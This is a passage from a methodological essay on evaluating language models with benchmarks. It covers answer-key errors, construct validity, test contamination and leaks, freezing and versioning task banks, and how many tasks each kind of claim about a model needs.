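Searches for suspicious items save reviewers a lot of reading. Brunello and colleagues estimate that if a language model directed reviewers to the worst entries, checking under 20% of FOLIO would make 90% of it correct. Truong and colleagues flag items whose results don't rise and fall with the total score, which makes sense if the whole test measures one ability. But on a broad test, a good item can look faulty because it measures a different ability from the rest, as they acknowledge. These searches also don't reveal the overall error rate. To estimate that, reviewers have to check a random sample, and 200 items would measure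 a 5% error rate to within about 3 points.

### From BIG-bench to BIG-Bench Extra Hard

BIG-bench's successors have far fewer tasks. The table shows the smallest difference between two models that each test can detect with one run per item, calculated with the same formula as before.

| Test | Tasks | Items | Items per task | Detectable, whole test | Detectable, one task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
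| BIG-bench | 204 | varies | varies | | |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 | 6,511 | mostly 250 | 2 points | 12 points |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 23 | 4,520 | 200, but 120 in one task | 3 points | 13 points |
| Its mini version | 23 | 460 | 20 | 9 points | 42 points |

The count of 6,511 comes from *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), which lists 27 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard instead of 23 because two of the tasks come in three sizes, each counted separately.

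BIG-Bench Hard stopped being useful because models solved it, and adding more items of the same difficulty would not have helped. *HyperLogic* (2026), a paper about a Chinese-language logic test, shows that this problem is common, with three leading models scoring within three points of one another on five of seven existing reasoning benchmarks. On the new test's easier questions, seven models also scored within 5.9 points of one another, but on its harder set, which has only 195 items, they ranged from 44.6% to 77.6%. So a couple of hundred hard questions can separate models better than thousands of easy ones.

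When Kazemi and colleagues introduced BIG-Bench Extra Hard in 2025, the best reasoning model got 54.2% of the questions right and the best general-purpose model 23.9%. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026) gives 74.4% for Gemma 4 31B, up from 19.3% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Gemma 4 31B is a fairly small open model that ranked 43rd in a human-voted ranking in June, so the best closed models probably score higher. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate in months.

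A low score on the new test doesn't always measure reasoning either. According to *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B got 7.9% on it, but the scoring program could not extract a final answer from 42.9% of the model's outputs. Among the outputs with a readable answer, the score is about 14%. Some of the unreadable outputs may have contained the right answer, and others may have had no answer. Having 4,520 items doesn't fix this problem, because all of them are subject to it.

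### One total, 23 small tests

An overall score can hide opposite results. Suppose model A beats model B by 10 points on 12 of the 23 tasks and loses by 10 points on the other 11. If the tasks are the same size, A leads by 0.4 points overall, and a reader would conclude that the models perform about the same.

A small gain in the total score can also come from one task or many. *ReSyn* (2026) trained a small model on computer-generated reasoning tasks and raised its score on BIG-Bench Extra Hard by about three points, to 14.3%. A 70-point gain on a single task would have raised the total by the same amount. To address this, the paper compares its models task by task, using a strict 1% threshold for significance. But each comparison uses only 200 items, so it will usually miss a difference of less than about 13 points. In the mini version of the benchmark, a single task has fewer items than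 many hand-written banks.

One remedy is to report a harmonic mean alongside the ordinary average, as Kazemi and colleagues did. It divides the number of tasks by the sum of 1 ÷ score over the tasks, which makes it very sensitive to low scores. A model with 60% on 22 tasks and 2% on the last one has an ordinary average of 57.5% but a harmonic mean of 26.5%. The best reasoning model's 54.2% became 44.8% by this measure, while the best general-purpose model's 23.9% became 9.8%, so the general-purpose model's scores must have been very uneven across tasks. Google DeepMind's 74.4% for Gemma 4 is an average over questions, so it is not comparable with the 44.8%.

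If the claim is about reasoning in general, the number of task families matters more than the number of items. Suppose a model's scores on the 23 tasks have a standard deviation of 25 points. The usual formula, applied to the 4,520 items, gives a standard error of about 0.7 points. Treating the tasks as a random sample of reasoning tasks gives 25 ÷ √23, or 5.2 points, and even that is optimistic because nobody drew the tasks at random.

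### From 273 hand-written items to 44,000

The Winograd Schema Challenge is a hand-written test of common sense, with 273 items in its usual version. Each item asks what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. The pairs work like a contrast set, because a model that ignores the meaning can get both right only by luck.

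WinoGrande, from 2019, scaled the idea up to about 44,000 items by paying crowd workers to write them. For a model that scores 90%, this lowers the standard error from 1.8 points to 0.14. But people who write thousands of sentences leave patterns in them. In the invented example "The lorry overtook the bicycle because it was going so fast," a model can correctly match "it" to the lorry without understanding overtaking, because "fast" appears with "lorry" more often than with "bicycle".

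Suppose such a clue gives away the answers to a fifth of the items, and a model with no understanding guesses the rest at random. It will score 60% instead of 50%. That score is about three standard errors above chance on a 273-item test, but more than 40 standard errors above chance on a 44,000-item test, where it looks like overwhelming evidence of common sense.

WinoGrande dealt with this by filtering out items that simple classifiers could solve too easily, an approach that Phang and colleagues later tested for fairness. The filter removes many of the clues from the larger test, but which items remain then depends on the model behind the classifiers.

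The small original had a few faults too. Vendrow and colleagues found five badly written items in a sample of 200. After they removed those, most of the leading models of January 2025 still failed one of the remaining items, in which a person stirs coffee with a pen and this "turned out to be a bad idea, because it got full of ink". The models said that "it" was the pen, not the coffee. One wrong answer lowers a model's score by only half a point, so only somebody who reads the items one by one will notice the error.

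### Does the test measure what its name says?

A test called "reasoning" may measure something else, such as reading ability, even if all the answer keys are right and the scoring is flawless. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure.

In November 2025, Bean and colleagues published the largest review of this question for language models. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and selected 2,189 by keyword. They used GPT-4o mini to narrow those to 522. Then 29 experts read those 522 and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. The experts answered 21 questions about each one.

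| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Defines what it wants to measure | 78.2% |
| Of those definitions, share that are contested | 47.8% |
| Gives any evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
| Compares the results with a similar benchmark | 35.2% |
| Compares models with people | 32.4% |
| Uses error bars or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The percentages are approximate. For the 46 papers that two experts read, agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out tests that companies publish without a conference paper, and it stops in 2024.

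The review ends with eight recommendations. Benchmark designers should define the ability they want to measure and make sure nothing else, such as a difficult answer format, affects the score. They should choose a representative set of items, acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse, and prepare for leaks. They should also report the uncertainty in the results, study the errors, and explain why the test is a valid measure. Only the advice on statistics concerns sample size, and Bean and colleagues say that a smaller, well-designed test can be more valid than a larger one.

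They apply the list to GSM8K, where a wrong answer can come from poor reading, poor reasoning or poor arithmetic. They suggest letting models answer with a formula that a computer then works out, which would remove the arithmetic errors. They call GSM8K "a generally valid benchmark" for school mathematics, which seems fair. But they pass it on their checklist for having human annotators test the questions before release, and about 9% of the questions were still faulty.

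How hard a test is for people is poor evidence of what it measures in a model. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, makes this point about FrontierMath, whose designers say that its problems require deep understanding. A mathematician may need it, but a machine might find the numerical answer another way, and the test scores only the answer. Fodor's low opinion of the models dates from February 2025 and is now outdated, but the argument about tests still holds and applies equally to a test made of a dozen riddles.

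### Can validity be measured?

If two tests measure the same ability, language models that do well on one should do well on the other. Psychologists use latent factor models to infer abilities from such correlations. But larger language models tend to do better at everything, so almost all tests correlate, just as height and vocabulary correlate among schoolchildren because both increase with age. A strong common factor may therefore reflect "general reasoning" or only the number of parameters.

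Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tries to separate the two with a three-level statistical model. In this model, a language model's size affects its abilities, its abilities affect its scores, and each score also contains measurement error. Earlier factor models left out size, while methods that predict scores from size left out measurement error.

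Kearns fitted all three kinds of model to a large set of BIG-Bench Hard results from a public leaderboard. The new version fitted the data better than the ordinary factor model, and the dominant factor that had stood in for size disappeared. The new version also predicted results on tests outside the original data more accurately than the size-based method did.

This step is useful because it makes a claim about validity testable. If a supposed reasoning ability doesn't help predict scores on a new reasoning test, the label is wrong. But good predictions show only that the tests have something in common, which may not be reasoning. A shared answer format or a shared weakness in the scoring would also make scores correlate. The method also requires each model's size, which companies mostly keep secret for their best models.

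### A hundred questions out of 14,000

Large tests are expensive to run, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate the full score from a few questions. For example, tinyBenchmarks (2024) uses 100 questions to estimate a model's score on all 14,042 in MMLU. A large hand-written bank has about as many questions, but it isn't meant to estimate the score on a larger test.

The general approach is to collect many earlier models' answers to the full test and group the questions that the same models tend to get right or wrong. One question from each group then represents the whole group. If a group contains 3% of the questions, its representative counts for 3% of the estimate. This works because large tests are repetitive. Fodor cites research showing that models' results on questions from the same benchmark are often highly correlated, partly because the questions resemble each other.

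Such a subset can be more accurate than 100 random questions, which would have a standard error of 4 points for a model that scores 80%. But its accuracy depends on a new model succeeding and failing in the same patterns as the old ones. If a new training method makes a model much better at only half the questions in a group, the estimate will be too high if the representative question is in that half and too low if it isn't. This is most likely with models unlike any earlier ones, which are often the ones people most want to test. A random subset, like the 20 questions per task in the mini version of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, is less precise but doesn't rely on old models.

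The subset also has the same faults as the full test. In the example with 5% wrong keys, a perfect subset would estimate 85.5%, the score on the full test, rather than the true 90%. The faulty questions may form a group, since strong models fail them together, and a question with a wrong key would then represent that group in the subset.

A hand-written bank isn't a sample from a larger test, so it can't estimate a score on one. But its author can write a question about a mistake that none of the benchmark's 14,042 questions test for, and that no selection of those questions could reveal.

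## Why freeze a task bank, and what does freezing cost?

An evaluator freezes a task bank by fixing its items, answer keys and scoring rules before testing any model. This makes results comparable and keeps the evaluator from adjusting the test to suit a model's answers, even unintentionally. But developers can eventually train on a public bank that never changes, by accident or on purpose, and a bank of a few dozen tasks is especially easy to memorise.

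### What has to stay the same?

Two scores are comparable only if they come from the same items, answer keys, scoring code, prompts and settings, and if the model version is known for each. Changes to the test alone can greatly alter a score, as with the corrected FOLIO key and Jo's first scoring program for the car-wash question.

The model is the hardest part to hold fixed. A company can update a commercial model, and different providers can run the same model with different limits on input length or with less precise arithmetic. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, therefore recommends recording the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and every relevant setting. It also recommends numbering each version of a test. A bug fix changes 1.0.0 to 1.0.1, an addition or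 adjustment changes it to 1.1.0, and a significant design change makes it 2.0.0.

Evaluators can run even a well-known test differently. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch runs 484 of the 500 programming tasks, and in February 2026 it significantly upgraded its scaffold, the software through which a model works on the tasks. A model that solves 80% of the 484 tasks would score between 77.4% and 80.6% on all 500, so the missing tasks have little effect on the score. The new scaffold could have a larger effect, but Epoch would have to rerun older models to measure it.

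### What does fixing the test in advance prevent?

Suppose a model solves 24 of 30 tasks, and the author then drops ten of the solved ones as too easy. The failure rate rises from 20% to 30%, although the model is the same. Stopping at the first failure also inflates the rate. A model that fails 20% of tasks will appear to fail 40% on average, because a failure on the first task counts as 100%, on the second as 50%, and so on. Neither practice affects the claim that the model fails at least one task.

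Rewriting answer keys after seeing the answers is harder to judge, because some keys are wrong. If the author rereads the six answers marked wrong and decides that three are acceptable, the score rises from 80% to 90%. But nobody has reread the 24 answers marked correct, and some of those may match a faulty key. It is safer to write the audit rules first, hide from the reviewer which model gave each answer, and rescore every model with the corrected key under a new version number.

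Trying out prompts on the tasks used for the final score also biases that score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the reported score. In a bank of 30, that leaves six to nine tasks for the score. The same guidance notes that the absolute number of tuning items matters more than the percentage, so the author of a small bank would do better to write a few extra tasks for tuning and use the whole bank for the score.

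The scoring rules in *IatroBench* (2026), a preregistered test of what models leave out of medical advice, changed after registration. The plan was to exclude empty answers and average the scores within each scenario. The researchers instead analysed individual answers and gave GPT-5.2's empty ones a score of 4 for omission. Under the original rules, five of the six models met the criterion for the first hypothesis and GPT-5.2 did not (p = 0.08). The researchers published both the original rules and the changes, so readers can decide which they prefer.

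An evaluator can document the order of events with hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing a single character in the file changes the code. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) recorded its system, data files, scoring program and hypotheses, with hashes, before producing any model output on a test, and then ran each test once. After a measurement flaw was found in earlier tests, the paper added a dated amendment for the third test before any of that test's answers were read.

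### Frozen, secret and preregistered

A frozen bank doesn't change. A secret bank is one the models' developers haven't seen. In a preregistered study, the evaluator fixes the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the results. A test can have any one of these properties without the others.

| Test | Frozen | Secret | Preregistered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public questions that never change, with an analysis chosen afterwards | Yes | No | No |
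| A private bank whose owner swaps tasks every month | No | Yes | No |
| A published analysis plan for questions that a public generator will produce later | No | No | Yes |

A hash alone doesn't show when the evaluator made the file, so it isn't preregistration. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of open models, hashed its hypotheses and tests before the main run but describes the record as "self-attested, not a public preregistration". Its only outside timestamp dates from just before grading, when some of the outputs already existed.

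Preregistration also does less to prevent cheating in experiments that use language models than in those that use human volunteers. A researcher can privately run a released model as often as they like, find a prompt that gives the desired result, and then register it. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the whole experiment and running it on the next suitable model released. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, in two tasks with no real effect. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, the effect failed to appear on the next model about 73% of the time in both tasks. In the part they had preregistered, six of seven false effects disappeared.

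Chance may explain much of this in one of the tasks. The models had to say which of two days' meals contained fewer calories, for 100 pairs in which the second day was lower about half the time. Thomas and colleagues counted it as a false effect if a model chose the second day at least 53% of the time, which a model choosing at random would do in about 31% of runs. An accidental effect would therefore disappear on the next model about 69% of the time. The protocol is supposed to catch accidents too, but it can't test a claim about one existing model, such as "GPT-5.4 fails these tasks".

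### How do public tests leak?

One way to check whether a public test has leaked is to write a new test as similar to it as possible. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, producing GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems. Human writers looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones with a given number of steps, without help from language models. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed every check. The team dropped another 170 to match the size of GSM8K's answers, which avoids one of the main objections to GSM-Symbolic.

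The new problems seem to have matched the old ones well. When people had to pick the one new problem out of five, they succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They also solved slightly more new problems than old ones in 15 minutes (4.4 compared with 4.1).

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families showed a drop at almost every size, but the leading models of 2024 showed little or none. Even Phi-2, which dropped by 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems, so it had not simply memorised the old ones.

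Leaked questions probably explain only part of the drop in scores. Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers had trained on similar problems, or had kept whichever version of a model did best on GSM8K. Bean and colleagues warn that this happens even when developers act in good faith, because they adopt methods that raise the score.

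Picking the version with the highest score inflates that score much more on a small bank than on a large one. Suppose a developer compares ten equally good versions of a model, each with a 70% chance of solving any task, and their scores vary independently. The best of the ten will score about 83% on average on a bank of 30 tasks, and about 71% on a bank of 3,000.

By November 2026 some models were reproducing whole tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four public base models, meaning models not yet trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question from one of 20 benchmarks, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question and its reference answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval this way, including a spelling mistake, while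 DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

The researchers then recalculated the scores with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last of the four. But a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised, so the lower figure is not an estimate of its ability. The published numbers also allow a different comparison:

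| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | Items leaked | Score on leaked items | Score on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96% | 100% | 100% (six problems) |
| OpenBookQA | 85% | 99% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 80% | 92% | about 86% |

The model did almost as well on the items it hadn't written out. The leak may have barely raised its score, or the model may have trained on the remaining items too and the strict matching rule missed them. Distinguishing these explanations would require a newly written counterpart like GSM1k.

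*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports that two other models, working as coding agents, scored 13 and 16 points lower on 89 altered tasks than on the originals. This is weaker evidence of a leak, because the alterations may have made the tasks harder.

A small bank is easier to leak because one blog post can contain all of it, and a developer can fix a dozen failures with a few training examples without improving the underlying skill. The resulting inflation in scores is also harder to measure. If a model scores about 80%, the difference between its scores on 30 old tasks and 30 new ones has a standard error of about 10 points, so a drop of 8 points, the largest on GSM1k, could easily be due to chance. With 1,200 tasks in each set, the standard error would be 1.6 points.

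### What do the remedies lose?

| Remedy | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the items secret | Developers can't train on them | Outsiders can't inspect them |
| Replace the items on a schedule | Items can be newer than the training data | Scores from different dates aren't comparable |
| Generate new instances | Fresh items on demand | Every item follows the same few patterns |

In July, NIST (2026) launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme of secret tests. Data providers submit an unpublished dataset and a task, model providers submit models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme began with three tests and results from a single model. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page, all three tests involve image analysis, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so they don't yet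 cover reasoning about text. NIST cautions in its *FAQs* against expecting similar results on new data and tasks.

Other evaluations already use secret tests. CAISI, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the model DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks. Two of them were held-out sets that CAISI had kept or obtained.

Secrecy makes faulty items harder to find. Outside researchers found the errors in GSM8K because they could read the questions, while users of a secret test have to trust its owner's checks. Delayed publication is a reasonable compromise. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private but promised to release it when three unrelated open models reached 95%, or in June 2025 at the latest.

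*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) also distinguishes five routes to contamination, and secrecy blocks only one of them, training on the test items. The model may still have trained on the documents behind the items, on later news that gives away the answers, or on many problems with the same pattern. It may also find the answers during the test, for example by searching the web. This last route depends on what the model could access in a particular run, so evaluators have to record that access with each score. The five categories are sensible, but the paper's full reporting scheme is hard to apply consistently. Two outside coders who used it on published documents had a median agreement of only 0.21, not far above chance.

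Regularly replacing a test's items keeps them newer than the models' training data. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes LiveBench, which adds new problems every month from recent programming, mathematics and reasoning challenges. This makes scores from different months harder to compare, since a model that scores 75% in June may be no better than one that scored 70% in May if June's problems were easier.

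New items can also have new faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified, which was increasingly contaminated, with SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

Generators can produce new items almost without limit. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) uses 44 types of task, such as Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi, each with more than 10¹⁵ possible problems. Programs check the solutions, so wrong answer keys should be rare. But all the experiments used the same random-number seed, 42, so anyone with the generator and the same settings could recreate the test and train on it. A new secret seed for each evaluation would prevent this.

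A developer could still train on other problems from the same generator and make a model better at Sudoku without improving its reasoning in general. Zhang and colleagues make the related point that generators that only change the numbers in a problem cover a tiny part of the space of possible problems.

Language models can write more varied questions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether three leading models could guess missing parts of questions, which is a sign of memorisation. The models succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. However, the source material may still have been in the training data, and somebody has to check the new answer keys.

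### A versioning rule for small banks

The author of a small bank can combine these remedies:

1. Divide the seed tasks at random into a public part and a secret part, and keep all variants of a seed task together. Publish the public part with its keys and audit notes, so that outsiders can see what the tasks are like.
2. Publish a hash of the secret part on a site that records the date. Base claims about models on the secret part, after a few outside reviewers have checked it in confidence.
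3. Give every change a new version number. When items change, run the old and new versions on the same models, with the same code and settings.
4. Publish secret tasks when they retire, so that anyone can check the hash and the keys.

The random division matters because an author who publishes the clearest tasks and keeps the rest secret gives outsiders a misleading sample. Testing a commercial model means sending the secret tasks to the company that runs it, so they need replacing from time to time even if nobody publishes them.

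The third step prevents mistakes like the following. Suppose two models get these scores:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 70% | 58% |
| Newer model | 82% | 68% |

If the author had tested the older model only on version 1 and the newer one only on version 2, the newer model would seem 2 points worse. The full table shows that the newer model leads on both versions and that version 2 is harder. If it had led by 25 points on version 1 and by only 5 on version 2, a leak of the old tasks could explain the smaller lead, although chance can also produce such a difference with a few dozen tasks. The author should run both versions as soon as the items change, because the company may withdraw the older model.

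## What size of study does each claim need?

One audited wrong answer is enough to show that a model fails a task. Showing that one model beats another by 10 points on a kind of task takes roughly 140 to 350 seed tasks, and a claim about reasoning in general takes dozens of task families. The table lists claims from weakest to strongest. M, A and B are models, and the task counts assume the tasks are unrelated.

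| Claim | Seed tasks | Variants | Runs | Models | Freezing and audit | What one can say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This model fails this task | 1 | None | 1, or 20 to show that it usually fails | 1 | Record the prompt and model version; audit the failure | "M got this task wrong in 17 of 20 runs." |
| It fails at some rate on this bank | The whole bank | All, or a random sample | 10 to 20 | 1 | Freeze first; audit the wrong answers and a sample of the right ones | "M got 22% of answers wrong on version 1.0 of this bank." |
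| It fails at some rate on this task family | 100 or more, sampled by a written rule | One per task | 1 | 1 | As above; keep every valid task, however models do on it | "M failed 22 of 100 tasks of this kind (95% interval 15% to 31%)." |
| A beats B on the family | 350, or 140 with five runs | One per task or run | 1 or 5 | 2 | As above; same tasks for both; name the comparison in advance | "A solved 10 points more of these tasks than B (interval 3 to 17)." |
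| One family is harder than another | 390 in each, or 185 with five runs | One per task or run | 1 or 5 | 1 | As above; set the difficulty by the same rule in both | "M failed more tasks of kind X than of kind Y when both took four steps." |
| Language models as a class share the weakness | 30 or more | A plain and an altered version of each | A few | All of a defined population, or a random sample | As above; check which models are related | "Eight of the ten companies' best public models had this weakness in November 2026." |
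| Models reason poorly in general | Dozens of families | One per task | 1 | As above | As above; outside authors, a human baseline and evidence of validity | "These models did worse than people on 14 of the 20 kinds of reasoning tested." |

The figures for comparing two models use Miller's sample-size formula and illustrative variances. With one run, the variance per task is 1/9 + 1/6 + 1/6, which gives 349 tasks. With five runs, it is 1/9 + 1/30 + 1/30, which gives 140. The 1/9 is the spread between tasks, and using its corrected value of 1/12 would lower the figures to 327 and 118.

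Comparing two families takes slightly more tasks because they have no tasks in common, so differences in task difficulty don't cancel out. If the chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a single answer in either family has a variance of 1/4, and detecting a 10-point difference takes 392 tasks per family.

For the last claim, if a model's scores vary between families with a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the BIG-Bench Extra Hard example, a margin of error of 5 points requires about 96 families. Choosing that sample would first require a list of the kinds of reasoning to sample from, which is very hard to make, so it is usually better to name the families tested.

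### A pilot with 18 tasks

A bank of 18 hand-written tasks, six in each of three families, is far too small to show whether model A beats model B in each family, but it makes a useful pilot. Running both models ten times on every task produces only 360 answers, and auditing them will probably reveal some faulty answer keys and scoring mistakes.

The pilot also supplies the variances for the sample-size formula. For each task, the author calculates how much a model's ten answers vary, then averages this over the tasks to get the answer noise. The task noise is the variance of the 18 average differences, minus the answer noise that remains after averaging ten runs. With Miller's values, that remainder is 1/30, so skipping the subtraction would give 0.144 instead of 0.111.

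Ten runs of 18 tasks measure the answer noise to within about a quarter. The task noise is much less certain because its estimate depends on only 18 differences. If the differences roughly follow a normal distribution, the true variance could be anywhere from 0.56 to 2.25 times the estimate. The table shows how this uncertainty affects the plan if the pilot gives exactly Miller's values and the answer noise is treated as known.

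| Pilot | Tasks needed, one run each | Tasks needed, five runs each |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 350 | 140 |
| 95% range from 18 tasks | 300 to 490 | 90 to 280 |
| 95% range from six tasks | 280 to 920 | 70 to 710 |

The last row applies if the author estimates each family separately, but its range of 70 to 710 is too wide to plan a study around. Pooling the families narrows the range but assumes that all three have the same task noise.

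Qiu found the same problem in real data. When pilots were built from six original questions, estimates of how much the spread of scores would grow in tests with fewer templates had errors mostly between −38% and +20%. With 15 questions, the range narrowed to −11% to +16%, and Qiu recommends using at least 15. A study planned with a standard deviation 38% too low needs 2.6 times as many tasks as expected.

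One solution is to write 140 tasks per family, test the models, and calculate the variance of the differences without looking at which model is ahead. If the variance is larger than planned, the author writes more tasks. The plan has to include this rule from the start, or the author could stop adding tasks when the result looks good.

If the author used the 18 pilot tasks for tuning, they can serve as published examples but shouldn't count towards the final score.

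### The main study

The full study covers three families and ten models. The table assumes that two reviewers each spend ten minutes solving and checking every seed task, and that checking one answer takes two minutes. It also assumes that half of the answers are wrong, which follows from Miller's assumption that the chances of a correct answer are evenly spread.

| | 350 tasks per family, one run | 140 tasks per family, five runs |
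|---|---|---|
| Seed tasks | 1,050 | 420 |
| Answers | 10,500 | 21,000 |
| Hours to check the tasks | 350 | 140 |
| Hours to check every wrong answer | 175 | 350 |
| Hours to check 400 sampled answers instead | 13 | 13 |

A complete audit takes around 500 hours for either design, or about three months of full-time work for one person. Sampling reduces the total to 363 hours for the first design and 153 for the second, which uses five runs. At an hour per task, writing the tasks takes 1,050 hours for the first design and 420 for the second. The second design is therefore better unless the models are very expensive to run.

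The sample should include answers that the program marked correct as well as those it marked wrong. The 400 answers in the table could be 200 of each. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. A sample isn't enough for existence claims, though, and each failure the author wants to cite needs its own audit.

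The five answers per task can come from five different wordings of the prompt, each answered once. This takes no more runs than repeating one prompt five times, and it also averages out the effect of the wording. Checking takes longer, because a reviewer has to confirm that each wording still poses the original problem.

These sizes are for one comparison chosen in advance. Ten models make 45 pairs, and with a Bonferroni correction for all 45, each family needs about 750 tasks with one run each, or 300 with five runs each. An author who mainly cares about A and B should say so before the study and treat the other 44 comparisons as exploratory.

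### What to cut first

Few authors of small banks have 500 hours for an audit. What they can safely drop depends on what they want to claim.

| Claim | Cut first | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| A model fails a task | All other tasks and models | The audit |
| Failure rate on the bank | Other models, then runs beyond ten | The frozen keys and scoring rules |
| Failure rate on the family | Repeated runs and extra variants | Seed tasks and the rule for sampling them |
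| A beats B | The other eight models, then two of the families | Seed tasks, and the same tasks for both models |
| One family is harder | All but one model | Tasks in both families, and the difficulty rule |
| Models as a class | Repeated runs, then tasks down to about 30 | Unrelated models |
| Reasoning in general | Tasks within each family | The number of families, and the human baseline |

The full study takes 420 tasks and 21,000 answers. Comparing only A with B on one family takes 140 tasks and 1,400 answers, and checking those tasks takes 47 hours.

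If the author can't write more tasks, running each task more times helps up to a point. Miller calculates that with 198 questions, running each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

### Many small banks in one index

Another option is to combine many small banks into one score. Neel Nanda's *nocot-bench* (2026) does this for the skill of answering immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Its No-Chain-of-thought Reasoning Index (NCRI) combines 1,652 scored items from 20 banks, most of which are computer-generated. Two banks of school-contest mathematics count as one domain, so the index has 19 domains.

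A single NCRI bank is about the size of a large hand-written one. *The NCRI domains*, a companion page, describes a bank of 42 items that ask the model to apply a list of steps to a number, such as halving it if it is even and adding 5 if it is odd. Another bank has 48 items about potions that change colour. By Miller's formula, 42 items with one run each can detect differences between two models as small as 29 points, while all 1,652 items can detect differences as small as 4.6 points.

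Each bank contains several levels of difficulty, called rungs. The 42 number items form three rungs of 14, with two or three steps in the easiest and six to eight in the hardest. Nanda's reason for this design is that a model's score then declines gradually as tasks get harder, instead of collapsing at an arbitrary point. A statistical model similar to the one Keller and colleagues used combines the rungs:

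chance of a correct answer = c + (1 − c) × 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Here c is the score a model would get by always giving the rung's most common answer. On the hardest number rung, c is 0.286 (4 of the 14 items have the same answer) and the difficulty is 4.83. A model of ability 0, which scores 100 on the index, should get 29% right, almost entirely by luck. A model that scores 170 should get about 65%. Each extra 10 points on the index doubles the odds of solving an item, leaving aside lucky guesses.

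A claim that one task family is harder than another needs a rule for choosing which difficulty levels to compare. Fitted difficulties for arithmetic expressions range from −3.32 with one or two operations to +3.68 with eight to twelve. Those for a bank about applying edits to a configuration file range from −0.19 to +1.89, so either family can be the harder one, depending on the levels an author compares.

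Difficulty estimates for rungs this small are imprecise. Arithmetic with 16 operations has a fitted difficulty of +2.84 and arithmetic with 26 operations has +3.21. Both are lower than the estimate for eight to twelve operations, which comes from only 12 items. This order could be chance, but it could also arise because longer expressions may contain shortcuts or because only the 35 strongest models took the two longer rungs.

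The main scale uses 64 "sealed" rungs, meaning that the set is fixed, though nearly all the items are public. New models are scored using the existing difficulties, because recalculating them could change every model's rank even if no model had changed. Nanda had promised never to recalculate an earlier version, but did so for version 15.2 in September 2026, when 12 harder rungs were added. Scores from before and after can't be compared. The documentation states this clearly and keeps the old table available. Under the International Network's numbering scheme, however, the change called for a new main version number rather than a step from 15.1 to 15.2.

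Nanda tested 24 candidates for the harder rungs and kept those on which at least two models scored significantly above c. With 35 models, a rung could meet this criterion by chance. If every model had a 10% chance of answering each of 20 items correctly, and c were also 10%, a rung would pass about 45% of the time. With both at 5%, it would pass about 11% of the time. The real risk is probably lower, since models rarely reach c by guessing.

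An index like this can rank models much more precisely than any of its banks, and it covers more kinds of task than one author's dozen riddles. But the 4.6 points apply only to these 19 domains. If one model's lead over another varies between domains with a standard deviation of 10 points, the choice of domains adds a standard error of 2.3 points, more than the 1.6 points from the items. Diagnosing a model's weaknesses still depends on the individual banks, and on knowing what each one measures. For example, *The NCRI domains* warns that the potion bank mostly tests looking things up in a long table, although it looks like a test of following many steps.

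### What to report, and with what software

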